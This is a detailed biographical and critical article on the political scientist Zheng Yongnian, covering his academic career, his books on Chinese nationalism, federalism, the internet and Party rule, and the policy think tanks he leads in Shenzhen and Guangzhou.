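# Zheng Yongnian: Academic Career, Books and Policy Advice

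## Education and academic posts, 1981 to 2020

Zheng Yongnian (born 1962) is a Chinese political scientist who writes about how the Communist Party governs China and about the country's relations with other powers, especially the United States. He heads the School of Public Policy at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, Shenzhen (CUHK-Shenzhen), a mainland university despite its name, and a think tank in the same city. Foreign academics and reporters seek his views because he holds a Princeton doctorate, spent thirty years working outside China and still follows the Party closely. He has also written newspaper columns in Chinese since the early 2000s, and in 2020 he was one of nine scholars President Xi Jinping called in to discuss the next five-year plan. In his *Curriculum Vitae* (2023), Lynn White lists Zheng among his former doctoral students and describes him as a professor and "think-tank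 advisor to gov't".

CUHK-Shenzhen's *Dean's Profile* credits him with writing or editing more than a hundred books, ten of them monographs in English. Most must therefore be edited volumes or books in Chinese, and the total is a better measure of how busy he has been than of how much original research he has done.

### Peking University and Princeton

Zheng finished school in Yuyao, Zhejiang province, and entered Peking University in 1981. He received a bachelor's degree in international relations in 1985 and a master's in 1988. CUHK-Shenzhen lists the master's as law, whereas Zheng's own page, *ZHENG Yongnian WEBSITE*, dated July 2020, lists it as political science. The difference is probably one of translation, because Chinese universities place political science under the broad degree category of law. Zheng stayed on as a lecturer in the Department of Politics and Public Administration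 from 1988 to 1990.

Those years included the protests of 1989 and, just before them, a debate among Chinese intellectuals about "neo-authoritarianism". Its supporters held that China needed a strong central leadership to push market reform past the officials who stood to lose by it. They thought democracy should wait until China had a market economy and a middle class, as they believed had happened in South Korea and Taiwan. In November 1990 the journal *Asian Survey* published an article that examined this doctrine and criticised it from a democratic standpoint. *郑永年荣誉教授* ("Honorary Professor Zheng Yongnian"), a publication list from a policy institute at South China University of Technology in Guangzhou, lists Zheng and the American political scientist Mark Petracca as its co-authors.

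That attribution is doubtful. Other citations credit the article to Petracca and Mong Xiong, and Zheng omits it from his own list of publications, though that list is selective. Mong Xiong may have been a pen name, which would make sense for a Peking University lecturer criticising authoritarian doctrine the year after the crackdown. The Guangzhou list may also be wrong. Until the authorship is settled, the article does not prove that Zheng began his career as a democratic critic of the strong state.

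He moved to Princeton in 1990 and took a master's degree in political science in 1992 and a doctorate in 1995. White's list, a first-hand source, shows that White supervised him, but it gives no thesis titles. The thesis dealt with relations between the central government and the provinces, a subject close to White's own two-volume work on the local causes of China's reforms, *Unstately Power* (1998 and 1999). Its first volume won the Association for Asian Studies' prize for the best book on twentieth-century China. White was a visitor in 2000 at the Singapore institute where Zheng then worked, and in 2009 the two of them and Lu Yiyi published a four-volume collection, *The Politics of Modern China*.

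### The first articles and the 1995 book

The earliest article that can be firmly attributed to Zheng appeared in *Asian Affairs* in the winter of 1993. Its title is a question about whether nationalism, neo-authoritarianism and political liberalism were shaping political agendas in China, so he was certainly writing about neo-authoritarianism by then, whether or not he wrote the 1990 piece. He published two more articles in 1994, which together cover most of the subjects he has worked on since.

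In one paper, published in *Political Science Quarterly*, Zheng asked whether development and democracy were compatible in China. Xiaobo Lu reprinted it in a 2000 collection on old and new democracies, and Zheng returned to the question in his 2004 book, *Will China Become Democratic?* In the other, published in *The Pacific Review*, he examined the provinces' part in foreign trade and called the result "perforated sovereignty" in the title. Ivo Duchacek, a scholar of federalism, had used that phrase for states whose regional governments deal directly with foreigners, so that the capital no longer controls every contact across the border. The phrase suited China at the time because during the 1980s Beijing had let provinces run their own trading companies and keep part of the foreign currency they earned.

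In 1995 Zheng and Wu Guoguang, another of White's doctoral students, published a book in Chinese on central–local relations through the Hong Kong branch of Oxford University Press. In *Stille Föderalisierung oder kalte Desintegration?* ("Silent Federalisation or Cold Disintegration?"), Herrmann-Pillath and Zhu (1998) describe the book as a comprehensive programme for turning China into a federation and a sharp attack on Hu Angang, an economist who wanted a stronger central state. They add that it drew less attention abroad than the views it attacked.

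The dispute was about how to tell a strong state from a weak one. The central government's share of tax revenue had fallen during the reforms, and Hu took this as a sign of decline. Wu and Zheng replied that a state's strength could not be judged from fiscal figures alone, because there are two kinds of centralisation. A country is politically centralised when one authority makes the decisions that bind everybody, and administratively centralised when the same authority also manages local affairs. Alexis de Tocqueville made much the same distinction in the 1830s, when he found a great deal of political centralisation in the United States and very little administrative centralisation. If the distinction holds, a central government can leave schools, roads and a good part of the taxes to the provinces and still control national policy.

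Hu's side could fairly reply that a central government short of money cannot easily enforce its laws or narrow the gap between rich and poor provinces. Beijing had already begun to act on that worry in 1994, with a tax reform that raised its share of tax revenue. The federal programme of 1995 did not become policy, but the research behind it contributed to "de facto federalism", Zheng's later term for a China that is unitary in law but whose provinces hold lasting powers of their own in practice. He and Wu had proposed a federation in 1995, whereas the later term describes something he believes already exists.

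### Fellowships, Singapore and Nottingham

From 1995 to 1997 Zheng held a fellowship in a programme on international peace and security, funded by the Social Science Research Council, an American research funder, and the MacArthur Foundation. Biographical accounts commonly put him at Harvard for these two years. They may well be right, but neither CUHK-Shenzhen nor the Boao Forum for Asia's speaker profile, *ZHENG Yongnian* (2017), names a host university, and Zheng's own page doesn't mention the fellowship. During this period he turned to nationalism, the subject of his first book in English, *Discovering Chinese Nationalism in China* (1999).

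In 1997 Zheng joined the East Asian Institute (EAI), a research institute at the National University of Singapore (NUS) that had opened that April. Goh Keng Swee, then Singapore's deputy prime minister, had founded the EAI's first predecessor in 1983 to study Confucianism. The government wanted to teach Confucian ethics in secondary schools at the time. An institute for East Asian political economy later replaced it, and the EAI succeeded that institute to follow political, social and economic development in the region, mainly in China. Zheng was a research fellow at the EAI and became a senior research fellow in 2002.

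Much of his work at the think tank in these eight years closely followed events in Beijing. He published an article on Jiang Zemin's agenda at the 1997 Party congress and another in 2000 on how power would pass to the next generation of leaders. His books in Chinese covered Premier Zhu Rongji's reforms (1999), Jiang's legacy (2002) and the new policies of Hu Jintao and Wen Jiabao (2004). He edited a volume on the SARS epidemic with the economist John Wong, and one on the Party in the Jiang era with the historian Wang Gungwu, the EAI's director. He also produced work less tied to current events, including articles on the rule of law and on social protest, and a monograph with Cambridge University Press, *Globalization and State Transformation in China* (2004).

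Zheng received a second MacArthur award during this Singapore period, but sources differ on the date. CUHK-Shenzhen dates it to 1998–2000. The Boao Forum profile and Nomura's *Zheng Yongnian*, a speaker's profile from the Japanese financial group, both date it to 2003–2004. These two profiles are so alike in wording that they probably draw on the same biographical note, so they should not count as independent sources. Either date falls within his first period at the EAI and does not change the order of his posts. The award was probably a research grant rather than one of the foundation's "genius" grants, which run for five years, longer than either set of dates.

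Zheng moved to Britain in 2005 to become professor and research director of the China Policy Institute, a University of Nottingham think tank on contemporary China. The Boao Forum calls him its founding research director. South China University of Technology lists his post as professorial research fellow and describes the institute as part of Nottingham's school of contemporary Chinese studies.

Around this time Zheng began to write more articles with co-authors, and more about economics. On the Guangzhou list, he is the sole author of all nine English-language articles dated from 1993 to 2002, but eight of the nine dated from 2006 to 2008 have co-authors. With Minjia Chen, Jingtao Yi and others he wrote about the value of China's currency, the growth of its foreign reserves, its trade imbalance with the United States and the gap between its rich and poor regions. One article argued for "green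 GDP", a measure of output that subtracts the cost of environmental damage. The only article he wrote alone in those years was about the sources of de facto federalism, and his book of that name followed in 2007. Stanford University Press published *Technological Empowerment*, his study of the internet and the Chinese state, in 2008.

He also advised the United Nations Development Programme on rural development and democracy in China. The Boao Forum mentions this work but does not date it.

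### Director of the East Asian Institute

Zheng returned to Singapore in July 2008 to direct the EAI. He took over from Dali Yang, who had also written his doctorate under White. Many of Zheng's books from the next decade are collections with colleagues. He and Lance Gore edited *China Entering the Xi Jinping Era* (2014) and a later volume on how the Party consolidated its rule. He wrote with Yang Lijun about nationalist "angry youth" and with Yu Hong about state-owned companies in resource-rich provinces. He and Huang Yanjie wrote *Market in State* (2018), on the political economy of the Chinese state.

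His Chinese readership shifted in the same years. The Guangzhou list has thirteen books in Chinese dated from 1995 to 2008, all published in Hong Kong, Taipei or Singapore. Mainland presses published all seven dated from 2010 to 2012, five of them in 2011. Zheng had been publishing articles in mainland journals since at least 2001, but readers could now easily buy his books in provincial Chinese bookshops. Chinese officials were also looking for ideas on the subjects these books covered (the "China model", the enemies of reform, and the defence of society against the market). Zheng was becoming a participant in mainland policy debate while directing an institute in Singapore, some ten years before he moved to the mainland.

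Zheng also did a good deal of editing. He describes himself as the founding editor of *China: An International Journal*, which reached its eighteenth volume in 2020 and so must have started in 2003, during his first period at the EAI. By 2017 he was also editing *East Asian Policy*, the institute's other journal. He has edited the China Policy Series at Routledge and co-edited a series on contemporary China at World Scientific, a Singapore publisher. CUHK-Shenzhen still lists both book series, but it lists Springer Nature's *The Asian Review of Political Economy* instead of the two EAI journals.

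These positions gave him a say in which research on China reached an English-speaking audience. They are a fair sign of his standing among publishers, but a weaker sign of the quality of his own research. *China: An International Journal* published articles by Zheng in 2005 and 2020, as academic journals often do for their editors and founders. His articles in *The China Quarterly* and *Comparative Political Studies*, where he had no such role, are better evidence of what other specialists thought of his work.

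NUS suspended Zheng on 20 May 2019 after learning of a colleague's complaint of sexual harassment, the Malay Mail reported. In April 2020, after consulting the Attorney-General's Chambers, the police issued him a stern warning, which is not a conviction. NUS appointed a committee of inquiry in July, and he left the university in September. In November NUS announced that he had breached its code of conduct by hugging the colleague without her consent in May 2018. It could not establish her other allegations because it lacked evidence. NUS said that Zheng had admitted the hug. He told Dewey Sim and William Zheng, in *Chinese professor who breached Singapore university staff-conduct rule calls for explanation*, that there had been no "inappropriate physical contact". He also criticised NUS for barring him from his office when the investigation began and for continuing to support the complainant.

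Records give two dates for the end of his directorship. Sim and William Zheng report that he was director until May 2019 and then a research professor at the EAI until he left. Zheng Yongnian's own page and the Malay Mail also give 2019. CUHK-Shenzhen gives 2020, apparently because it includes his remaining time at NUS. The correct year is 2019, since the EAI had new leadership by June.

According to Sim's *Chinese professor investigated by Singapore university over sexual harassment claims*, NUS said that Zheng had resigned to join an institution overseas and was on leave until his contract ended in September 2020. His own page, dated July 2020, already describes him as a professor at CUHK-Shenzhen.

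## The main books and their arguments

Zheng is best known for the ideas in five English-language monographs. They cover nationalism, provincial taxes, the internet and other subjects, but he asks much the same question in each: how has the Party kept control of a country that its own reforms made harder to control?

### Nationalism in the 1990s

Zheng wrote *Discovering Chinese Nationalism in China* (1999) to challenge the view, then common in the United States, that a rising and nationalistic China would eventually threaten its neighbours. China's economy was growing fast, and in 1995 and 1996 its army had fired missiles into the sea near Taiwan. Zheng thought Western writers were judging Chinese nationalism by China's growing power, without looking closely at what Chinese nationalists were arguing about. His title recalls *Discovering History in China* (1984), where the historian Paul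 Cohen made a similar complaint about American histories of China.

Zheng found mostly worry in the Chinese debates. At home, the reforms had moved money and authority from Beijing to the provinces, and people no longer shared a belief in Marxism. Abroad, Western governments had imposed sanctions after 1989, and many Chinese thought the United States wanted to hold their country back. Zheng called the new nationalism a "voice" against an international order that nationalists considered unjust. He thought they wanted a better place in that order and had no plan to overturn it.

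The economists' dispute over tax revenue shows what he meant. Hu Angang and the political scientist Wang Shaoguang compared China with other former communist states, especially Yugoslavia, and feared that it too might break up. In the EAI working paper *Power to Dominate, Not to Change*, Zheng (2009) recalls their conclusion that even a democratic China would need a centralised state. Their nationalism was directed inwards, as they wanted a stronger government in Beijing rather than other countries' territory. China's leaders promoted patriotism but tried to limit popular anger because they needed foreign trade and investment.

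A test of this account came in May 1999, when NATO aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and crowds stoned the American embassy in Beijing. Peter Hays Gries, an American political scientist, argued in *China's New Nationalism* (2004) that popular nationalists acted out of real anger and hurt pride, and that the Party could not simply turn these feelings on and off. Zheng could answer that the government ended the protests within days and took China into the World Trade Organization two years later. A bigger problem is that he traced nationalism to weakness, which suits the anxious China of the 1990s well but gives little guidance on how a strong and confident China will behave.

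### De facto federalism

In *De facto federalism in China* (2007), Zheng returned to the subject of his thesis and asked how China had come to work so much like a federation.

His definition starts from an explicit or implicit bargain in which the provinces receive benefits and their officials promise in return to "behave in certain ways on behalf of the center". Zheng sets three conditions. Each level of government must have the final say in certain fields. The provinces must have the main responsibility for the economy within their borders and, to some extent, for politics. Finally, decentralisation must have gone so far that Beijing finds it difficult, perhaps impossible, to impose its will on the provinces or change the division of powers on its own.

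A constitutional federation such as Germany or the United States meets the last condition by law, because its constitution divides powers between two levels of government and courts can stop either level from taking the other's. China has no such division, so Zheng looks at how governments behave. The last condition also separates de facto federalism from mere decentralisation, in which a central government delegates powers that it can take back at any time. Under the arrangement he describes, Beijing alone decides foreign policy, defence and population planning, while local governments handle public security, roads, schools and most economic matters.

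Zheng names three ways Beijing and the provinces deal with each other: coercion, bargaining and reciprocity. In coercion, Beijing gives an order and punishes officials who disobey. In bargaining, the two sides negotiate over matters such as taxes and investment. Reciprocity is less formal. Each side considers the other's interests because it expects to need the other's help again, an expectation that game theorists call the "shadow of the future".

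Party leaders appoint provincial secretaries and governors, but these officials also form the largest bloc in the Central Committee, which formally chooses the leaders, so each side has a reason to reciprocate. The political scientist Susan Shirk called this "reciprocal accountability". Zheng uses her idea to explain how reform survived in the 1980s. Reformist leaders could "play to the provinces" by offering promotion to officials who supported them. Provincial officials could "play to the center" and use their weight in the Central Committee to keep growth-friendly policies going.

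Guangdong, the rich southern province next to Hong Kong, is Zheng's main example of coercion. It had gained more than almost any other province from the opening to foreign trade, and its officials had become used to acting independently. Beijing responded with a campaign against Guangdong "localism", and in 1998 it appointed an outsider, Li Changchun, as provincial Party secretary. But Zheng also discusses the limits of the appointment system in part of the chapter. A new secretary still needs local officials to carry out his orders, and he inherits a province with its own companies and sources of income.

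Zheng credits this system with much of China's growth. Provinces competed for investment, and an official who taxed businesses too heavily risked losing them to a neighbour. Beijing even let local governments keep accounts it could not see, so it could not easily take the money. But trade between provinces suffered, and Chinese economists complained of "dukedom economies". Zheng cites a World Bank study from the early 1990s that put trade between provinces at 22 per cent of GDP, compared with 28 per cent among members of the European Community and 27 per cent among the republics of the former Soviet Union.

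The tax reform of 1994 is the hardest test for the theory. The shares below come from the official statistics that Zheng reproduces.

| Year | Central share of government revenue | Central share of government spending |
|---|---|---|
| 1984 | 40.5% | 52.5% |
| 1993 | 22.0% | 28.3% |
| 1994 | 55.7% | 30.3% |
| 2006 | 52.8% | 24.7% |

Beijing more than doubled its share of revenue in a single year, which makes it hard to believe that it had lost the power to change the division of authority. The best reply is that Beijing had to pay for the change by promising each province no less than its 1993 revenue. That gave provinces a good reason to collect, or at least report, as much as they could that year, and local revenue rose by 35 per cent, after a rise of 13 per cent the year before. The spending figures also support Zheng's argument, because provinces and lower governments still did most of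 the spending, though they had come to rely on Beijing for much of the money.

Beijing's control over appointments also makes it harder to call China federal. Some economists attribute China's success to Beijing's ability, which Moscow lacked in the 1990s, to promote governors whose economies did well and dismiss those who disobeyed. Zheng accepts this, and even calls control over personnel the centre's "ultimate trump card". A governor whom Beijing can dismiss is much weaker than an American governor, so "federalism" overstates the provinces' autonomy. The term better describes how policy was made and carried out in the 1980s and 1990s than who would win an open conflict.

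By 2009 Zheng had become more critical of the arrangement. He argued that Beijing could dominate the provinces but not change them, because rich provinces were strong enough to resist its policies and poor ones were too weak to carry them out. Taking power back from the provinces kept Beijing dominant but discouraged them from trying their own reforms. He therefore wanted a second stage of decentralisation that went beyond federalism, in which the state as a whole would hand power to companies and citizens. Its economic results would include private property rights and less government intervention, and its political results civil society and democratisation.

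### Voice and exit on the internet

In *Technological Empowerment*, Zheng argued that both the Chinese government and its citizens could gain from the internet. Many people in the West had assumed that either the censors or the users would have to lose, and in 2000 President Bill Clinton joked that controlling the internet in China would be like nailing Jell-O to a wall. In Zheng's view, the government could use the internet to modernise the economy and to learn about problems that local officials hid, while citizens could use it to share information and organise. He found that it had made the government more open and accountable, and that many of its effects were too scattered for the state to control. State and society also changed each other as they interacted online.

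Zheng borrowed two terms from the economist Albert Hirschman to explain why some online campaigns succeed and others end in arrests. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), Hirschman pointed out that people unhappy with a company or organisation can leave it (exit) or complain in the hope of improving it (voice). Zheng uses "voice" to mean asking the state to change a policy or punish an official while accepting Party rule, and "exit" to mean rejecting that rule, for example by setting up a rival party or calling for a region's independence.

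The difference between voice and exit matters because officials are divided. When citizens use voice, reform-minded leaders can point to public anger in arguments with their colleagues and make concessions without putting the regime at risk. The state also learns where it is failing. Reformers and hardliners feel equally threatened by campaigners who choose exit, and unite against them.

The death of Sun Zhigang in 2003 is a clear case of voice. Sun, a young graphic designer, was working in Guangzhou when police detained him because he could not show a residence permit. He died in custody after a beating. A local newspaper exposed the case, the story spread quickly online, and about three months after his death the government abolished the system under which police had held him. By contrast, the organisers of the China Democracy Party used email in 1998 to spread their plans for an opposition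 party, and by the end of the year courts had given its leading members long prison sentences.

These cases fit the theory, but others do not. In April 1999 about ten thousand followers of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement, gathered quietly outside the leaders' compound in Beijing to ask for legal recognition and the release of detained members. By Zheng's definition this was voice, yet the government banned the movement three months later. Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts, who studied millions of Chinese social media posts, reported in 2013 that censors often left harsh criticism of the government alone but deleted posts about events that might bring people onto the streets, even when the posts supported the government. Censors seem to care more about people's ability to organise a crowd than about what the crowd wants. Zheng's distinction explains why leaders make concessions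 better than it explains whom they suppress.

### The Party as organizational emperor

In *The Chinese Communist Party as Organizational Emperor*, Zheng (2010) asks what kind of organisation can bargain with its provinces, make concessions to its critics and still refuse to share power. The book begins with a September 2007 open letter to the Party leader Hu Jintao, in which Li Rui, once Mao's political secretary, urged the Party to make its own democratic reform a priority. Zheng had to explain why such appeals from loyal insiders had achieved so little.

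Zheng argues that the Chinese Communist Party is a party only in name. As James O'Duibh (2013) puts it in a review of the book, European parties grew up inside existing states, where each represented one part of society and competed for a share of power. The Chinese party came before the People's Republic and built it. Its leaders therefore feel entitled to fill the state's offices with people of their choice, much as an emperor did. Zheng accepts that the Chinese imported the idea of a political party, but he considers the organisation they made of it a product of Chinese culture.

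Zheng defines "organizational emperorship" as the Party's domination of the state together with the party-state's domination of society. He calls the process that produces it "hegemonization", adapting a term from the Italian Marxist Antonio Gramsci, who used "hegemony" for rule that people come to accept as natural, so that the rulers seldom need force. Unlike an emperor, who was one man and passed the throne to a relative, the organizational emperor is a collective, so it needs rules for choosing new leaders and ways of training its officials. Zheng therefore gives one chapter to succession and another to the Party's schools.

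Zheng thinks the system survives by absorbing groups that could threaten it, such as the private businesspeople whom Jiang Zemin proposed admitting to the Party in 2001. Many rigid Chinese dynasties fell to forces outside their control, and the growing class of rich entrepreneurs might have become such a force. Zheng ranked their admission among the epochal political developments of the past century, according to a 2010 Taipei Times review that recommended the book despite its heavy prose. Admitting them also carries a risk, because the Party gives influence to groups it must then keep in check. Zheng expected democratic procedures to grow inside the Party and thought democratisation unavoidable in the long run, but he considered a Western-style democracy unlikely as long as the Party could renew itself in this way.

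The comparison explains why Party leaders treat organised opposition as rebellion, and why they have never fully separated the Party from the state. It explains less about where the Party's methods came from. Party cells in workplaces and central lists of posts for the Party to fill came from the Soviet Union, and communists used them in countries with no Chinese imperial past, such as Cuba. Zheng acknowledges the Leninist framework but gives it a smaller role than Chinese tradition.

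Taiwan is the most awkward case for Zheng. The Nationalist Party was also organised on Leninist lines and had the same imperial past. Taipei Times notes his finding that the party's founder, Sun Yat-sen, had opposed public associations outside it. Yet the Nationalists allowed rival parties from the late 1980s and lost the presidential election in 2000. Near the end of the book, Zheng claims that multiparty democracy in Taiwan had raised living standards less effectively than China's system and had led to "social decay" and "economic chaos". The reviewer saw this as a bias against democracy, and warned that others could use the argument from historical continuity against democratisation in China. The complaint about Taiwan is fair. China was growing faster, but Taiwan's income per head was still about four times as high when the book appeared, so it makes little sense to describe Taiwan as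 in economic chaos.

A newer objection is that Zheng overestimated how firmly the Party would bind its own leader. He thought the rules that had made succession more orderly after Mao's death were very important, because they distinguished a collective emperor from a personal one. But in 2018 China's legislature removed the two-term limit on the presidency, and in 2022 Xi Jinping began a third term as Party leader. The objection is right, though Zheng's general picture of Party domination has held up well.

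### Market in state

In *Market in State* (2018), Zheng and Huang Yanjie apply a similar idea to the economy. They ask how China could create so many markets without letting them escape the state's control, starting with imperial economic thought and continuing to the present.

*Market in State* divides China's economy into three layers. The bottom layer is a free market of small private businesses, such as family workshops and market stalls, where prices and competition decide most things. The top layer consists of large companies that the central government manages itself. In the "middle ground" between them, private firms need licences, land or loans from officials, and officials need the firms for tax revenue and growth. The state sets the limits of all three layers and can change them, hence the book's title. Liberal economists, by contrast, usually treat the market as a separate sphere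 that the state regulates from outside.

Zheng and Huang use "state capitalism" only for the top layer of the Chinese economy, though many writers apply it to the whole. The Party controls that layer directly. Around 2011 its personnel department, rather than the company boards, chose the heads of the 53 largest state-owned firms. But in 2018 Vice-Premier Liu He credited private businesses with more than 60 per cent of China's output and 80 per cent of its urban jobs, so applying the term to the whole economy would leave out most people's work. Zheng and Huang can still defend the book's subtitle, *The Political Economy of Domination in China*, against these figures by arguing that domination depends on who sets the limits, not on how much the state itself produces.

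The case of Ant Group, a private payments and lending company, supports the "market in state" theory. In November 2020 regulators stopped its record share sale two days before trading was due to start. The company had grown from the free market into finance, close to the top layer, and the state moved the limit. But the theory could also have explained the opposite decision. If the sale had gone ahead, one could have said that the state was giving the market room. The theory describes who has final authority, but it would need a rule for when the state steps in to be useful for making predictions.

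### The "China model"

Zheng's position on the "China model" follows from these books. The phrase spread in the 2000s and became fashionable after the financial crisis of 2008, when China kept growing while Western economies shrank. Admirers said China had found an alternative to liberal democracy and free markets. Many Chinese liberals replied that there was no model, only an unfinished transition whose burdens fell on workers and farmers. Some people inside the Party thought the term boastful and premature.

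Zheng argued that China has a model, meaning a recognisable way of developing that is continuous with its own history, and that the model will run into a systemic crisis without constant reform. His 2010 book in Chinese was titled *The China Model: Experience and Predicament*. The titles of his articles from those years, as listed by South China University of Technology, reflect the same view. In 2010 he asked scholars to take the politics out of research on the model, and in 2011 he called openness the life of China's political model. In early 2012 he warned that the economy, society and politics were in danger of closing up. He also wanted the government to treat housing as social policy, and he thought state-owned companies were expanding too fast for growth to last.

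This position let him defend the Chinese system abroad and criticise it at home, which probably helps explain his appeal to mainland publishers. The position is also hard to disprove, since he can credit any success to the model and blame any failure on a lack of reform. His own research raises a more serious doubt, because a model that depends on constant reform needs a government that can carry it out, and in 2009 he had argued that Beijing could dominate the provinces without being able to change them.

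## The research institutes in Shenzhen and Guangzhou

Since leaving NUS in 2020, Zheng has worked in Guangdong, the province he once used as his main example of how Beijing disciplines a rich region. He leads or chairs five bodies there, two of which are named Institute for International Affairs. One (the University IIA) is inside CUHK-Shenzhen. The other (the Qianhai IIA) works alongside it from Qianhai, a Shenzhen district set aside for cooperation with Hong Kong and for testing new economic rules.

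| Body | Opened | Zheng's post | Legal status |
|---|---|---|---|
| University IIA | 2020, under another name | Founding director | Part of CUHK-Shenzhen |
| Qianhai IIA | Between 2020 and 2022 | President | Apparently a separate organisation |
| School of Public Policy | 2024 | Dean | Part of CUHK-Shenzhen |
| Guangzhou Institute of the Greater Bay Area | By 2024 | Chairman of the board | Unclear |
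| Institute of Public Policy (IPP) | 2012 | Chair of the academic committee | Part of South China University of Technology |

### From the Advanced Institute to the two IIAs

Both IIAs go back to the Advanced Institute of Global and Contemporary China Studies, which CUHK-Shenzhen opened in September 2020 with Zheng as its head. The university wanted the institute to be a think tank for national policy, to bring together scholars from different countries, and to advise on the Greater Bay Area, China's plan to integrate Hong Kong, Macao and nine cities in Guangdong province (CUHK-Shenzhen, 2020). A vice mayor of Shenzhen spoke at the opening ceremony, and Zheng promised advice on "both ideas and on-the-ground actions" for major national decisions.

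The institute had a second opening on 31 December 2020, this time in Qianhai. The university's partner was the Qianhai Authority, which the Shenzhen government set up in 2010 to develop and run the district, according to the authority's *About Us*. The institute now had the narrower task of looking for new rules and standards that other countries could accept, according to Shenzhen Daily's *Institutes of policy studies, data economy inaugurated* (2021). Zheng told the audience that China was about to open up for a third time, and would do so "unilaterally", without waiting for other countries to lower their own barriers. According to *YU Hongjun Speaks at Qianhai Forum on Development and Mandate of Times*, from CISS, a research centre at Tsinghua University, he added that power over rules and discourse mattered more in this round than trade or technology. Shenzhen's Party chief, Wang Weizhong,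 sent a letter urging Qianhai to build a cluster of international think tanks.

The institute changed its name later. Newsgd's *It is urgent for Greater Bay Area to set unified rules* (2021) still identified Zheng as director of the Advanced Institute on 19 February 2021. By September 2022 the Institute for International Affairs, Qianhai (2022), had a bilingual brochure under the new name, which included photographs of the Advanced Institute's ceremonies among its own events. The brochure gives no date or reason for the change. The University IIA treats the same history as its own, and Zheng dates the University IIA's founding to 2020 in CUHK-Shenzhen's *Director's Welcome*.

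The two IIAs call themselves "one institute, two wings", but their English descriptions differ on whether one runs the other. In the 2022 brochure, the University IIA "operates" the Qianhai IIA. In *About Us*, from the Institute for International Affairs, Qianhai, the Qianhai IIA runs the University IIA. In CUHK-Shenzhen's *The Institute for International Affairs, Qianhai (IIA)*, the Qianhai IIA "co-operates with its counterpart in the University". The brochure's Chinese text supports this last version, so "operates" is probably a mistranslation.

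The best evidence that the Qianhai IIA is legally separate is a list of think-tank funding applications that the Qianhai Authority approved in 2024 (*2024年第一批智库发展专项资金审核通过名单*). The Qianhai IIA applied in its own right, under a full name beginning "Guangdong Province". If it were only an office of CUHK-Shenzhen, the university would probably have applied instead, as Shenzhen University and Sun Yat-sen University did. The prefix suggests that the institute is registered with the province, probably as a non-profit organisation. The separation seems to matter little in daily work. In 2022 the two IIAs shared a staff list on which everyone had a university email address, and new researchers joined on the Qianhai IIA's terms but could work on the university campus.

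### Staff, money and policy reports

The joint staff in 2022 included ten researchers, three visiting scholars and two research assistants. They staffed eight research centres and a laboratory that used machine learning to forecast political and economic trends, so a typical centre can have had no more than one or two people. All ten researchers had earned their doctorates outside mainland China, at Cambridge, Melbourne, Hong Kong and elsewhere, so they knew first-hand the Western social science that Zheng wants China to depend on less.

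Some of the money comes from government. In his *President's Message*, Zheng thanks "government at all levels" and the university for their support. The application approved in 2024 independently confirms the government funding, though the list shows no amounts. The Qianhai Authority's rules allow it to pay a think tank up to 6 million yuan a year. The IIAs also offer companies industry reports and forecasts of geopolitical risk.

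Donors also provide funding through the university's education foundation. In return, companies receive yearly advice on strategy, invitations to internal seminars and priority access to policy reports, on condition of strict confidentiality. Influential donors can join the committee that manages the fund. Think tanks elsewhere offer donors similar privileges, but here a company may privately see advice to the government on rules that affect its own business.

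The IIAs mainly produce policy reports for officials. Those listed for 2022 run from number 95 to number 139, more than one a week, so they must be closer to briefings than to research studies. About a third deal with the war in Ukraine, and others with Covid policy, financial sanctions and relations with South Korea. The IIAs also train officials and pay scholarships to doctoral students. According to Cremin (2024), in *SUSTech's Institute for Integrity signs memorandum of cooperation*, the Qianhai IIA agreed in January 2024 to work on anti-corruption research with another Shenzhen university, whose Party discipline secretary signed on its behalf.

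In the Chinese half of the 2022 brochure, the IIAs claim that central and local governments adopted most of their hundred or more reports, but in the English half they claim only that governments adopted or took notice of many recommendations. The Qianhai IIA later raised its total to more than 200 reports and kept the weaker English claim. It does not say which reports changed a policy.

A few titles did resemble later decisions. One report in 2022 urged China to offer its own solution for Ukraine, and Beijing published a twelve-point paper on the war in February 2023. Another, on how to change the direction of Covid policy smoothly, appeared some months before the government abandoned its zero-Covid policy in December 2022. But many other people were urging the same things, and the change in Covid policy was not smooth. The Qianhai Authority's funding shows that one public body thinks the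 institute worth supporting, but it isn't evidence that officials follow the institute's advice. Zheng's meeting with Xi Jinping isn't evidence of this either, since it took place in August 2020, a month before the Advanced Institute opened.

### The School of Public Policy

The IIAs had planned to combine a think tank with a graduate school, and the School of Public Policy was already on their organisation chart in 2022. CUHK-Shenzhen opened it on 13 September 2024 as its seventh school, with Zheng as first dean. In *School of Public Policy established in Shenzhen*, Chai (2024) counted 95 students in its two master's programmes, in public policy and urban studies. In *School of Public Policy of CUHK-Shenzhen inaugurated*, Wang (2024) reports that the School teaches only postgraduates and plans to add doctoral programmes. Press reports of the opening mention no donor or separate budget for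 the School.

CUHK-Shenzhen (2024) reported that Zheng gave the School three missions at the ceremony: to build a body of knowledge from China's modernisation and the latest international policy tools, to train people who understand Chinese public policy, and to prepare professionals for work in global governance. He also told Chai that the School would study how to encourage healthy competition in the Greater Bay Area and avoid harmful competition. He had already weighed the benefits and drawbacks of such competition in his work on de facto federalism.

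Guests at the opening included Carrie Lam, Hong Kong's former chief executive, and Long Yongtu, who negotiated China's entry into the World Trade Organization. The economist James Heckman, a Nobel laureate, sent a video message. The guest list is good evidence of Zheng's connections, but readers can learn little from it about the teaching. Zheng was still dean of the School and president of the Qianhai IIA in April 2026. That month, Yang quoted him on Shenzhen's plans for the Asia-Pacific summit in *承办APEC会议,对城市发展是无限机遇!* ("Hosting APEC is a boundless opportunity for the city!").

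### The Guangzhou institutes

The Guangzhou Institute of the Greater Bay Area is the hardest of the five to identify clearly. Newsgd's *Zheng Yongnian remains cautiously optimistic regarding China's geopolitical challenges in 2026* (2026) gives his title as chairman but does not identify the institute's founder or source of funding. The institute is easy to confuse with others in the city. GDUFS, a university of foreign studies, has a Greater Bay Area institute under the economist Shen Minghao, and South China University of Technology hosted the launch of another think tank on the subject in March 2018, according to China Daily's *Guangzhou launches new think tank* (2018).

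The institute's work overlaps with that of the Qianhai IIA. In 2024 Zheng and He Dongni published a paper in the bulletin of the Chinese Academy of Sciences on how the Greater Bay Area could become an international centre of science and technology. They argued that such a centre needs basic research, a way of turning research into products, and finance. The paper lists He Dongni under the Guangzhou institute and Zheng under the Qianhai IIA. Zheng also launched his book *New Growth Engines: Bay Area Economies* as the Guangzhou institute's chairman. In the book, according to Newsgd's *Why can world-class bay areas become new growth engines?*, he uses his own term, "geographically embedded world economic hubs", to explain the success of four bay areas. The term refers to places that attract capital, technology and skilled people and are then hard for them to leave.

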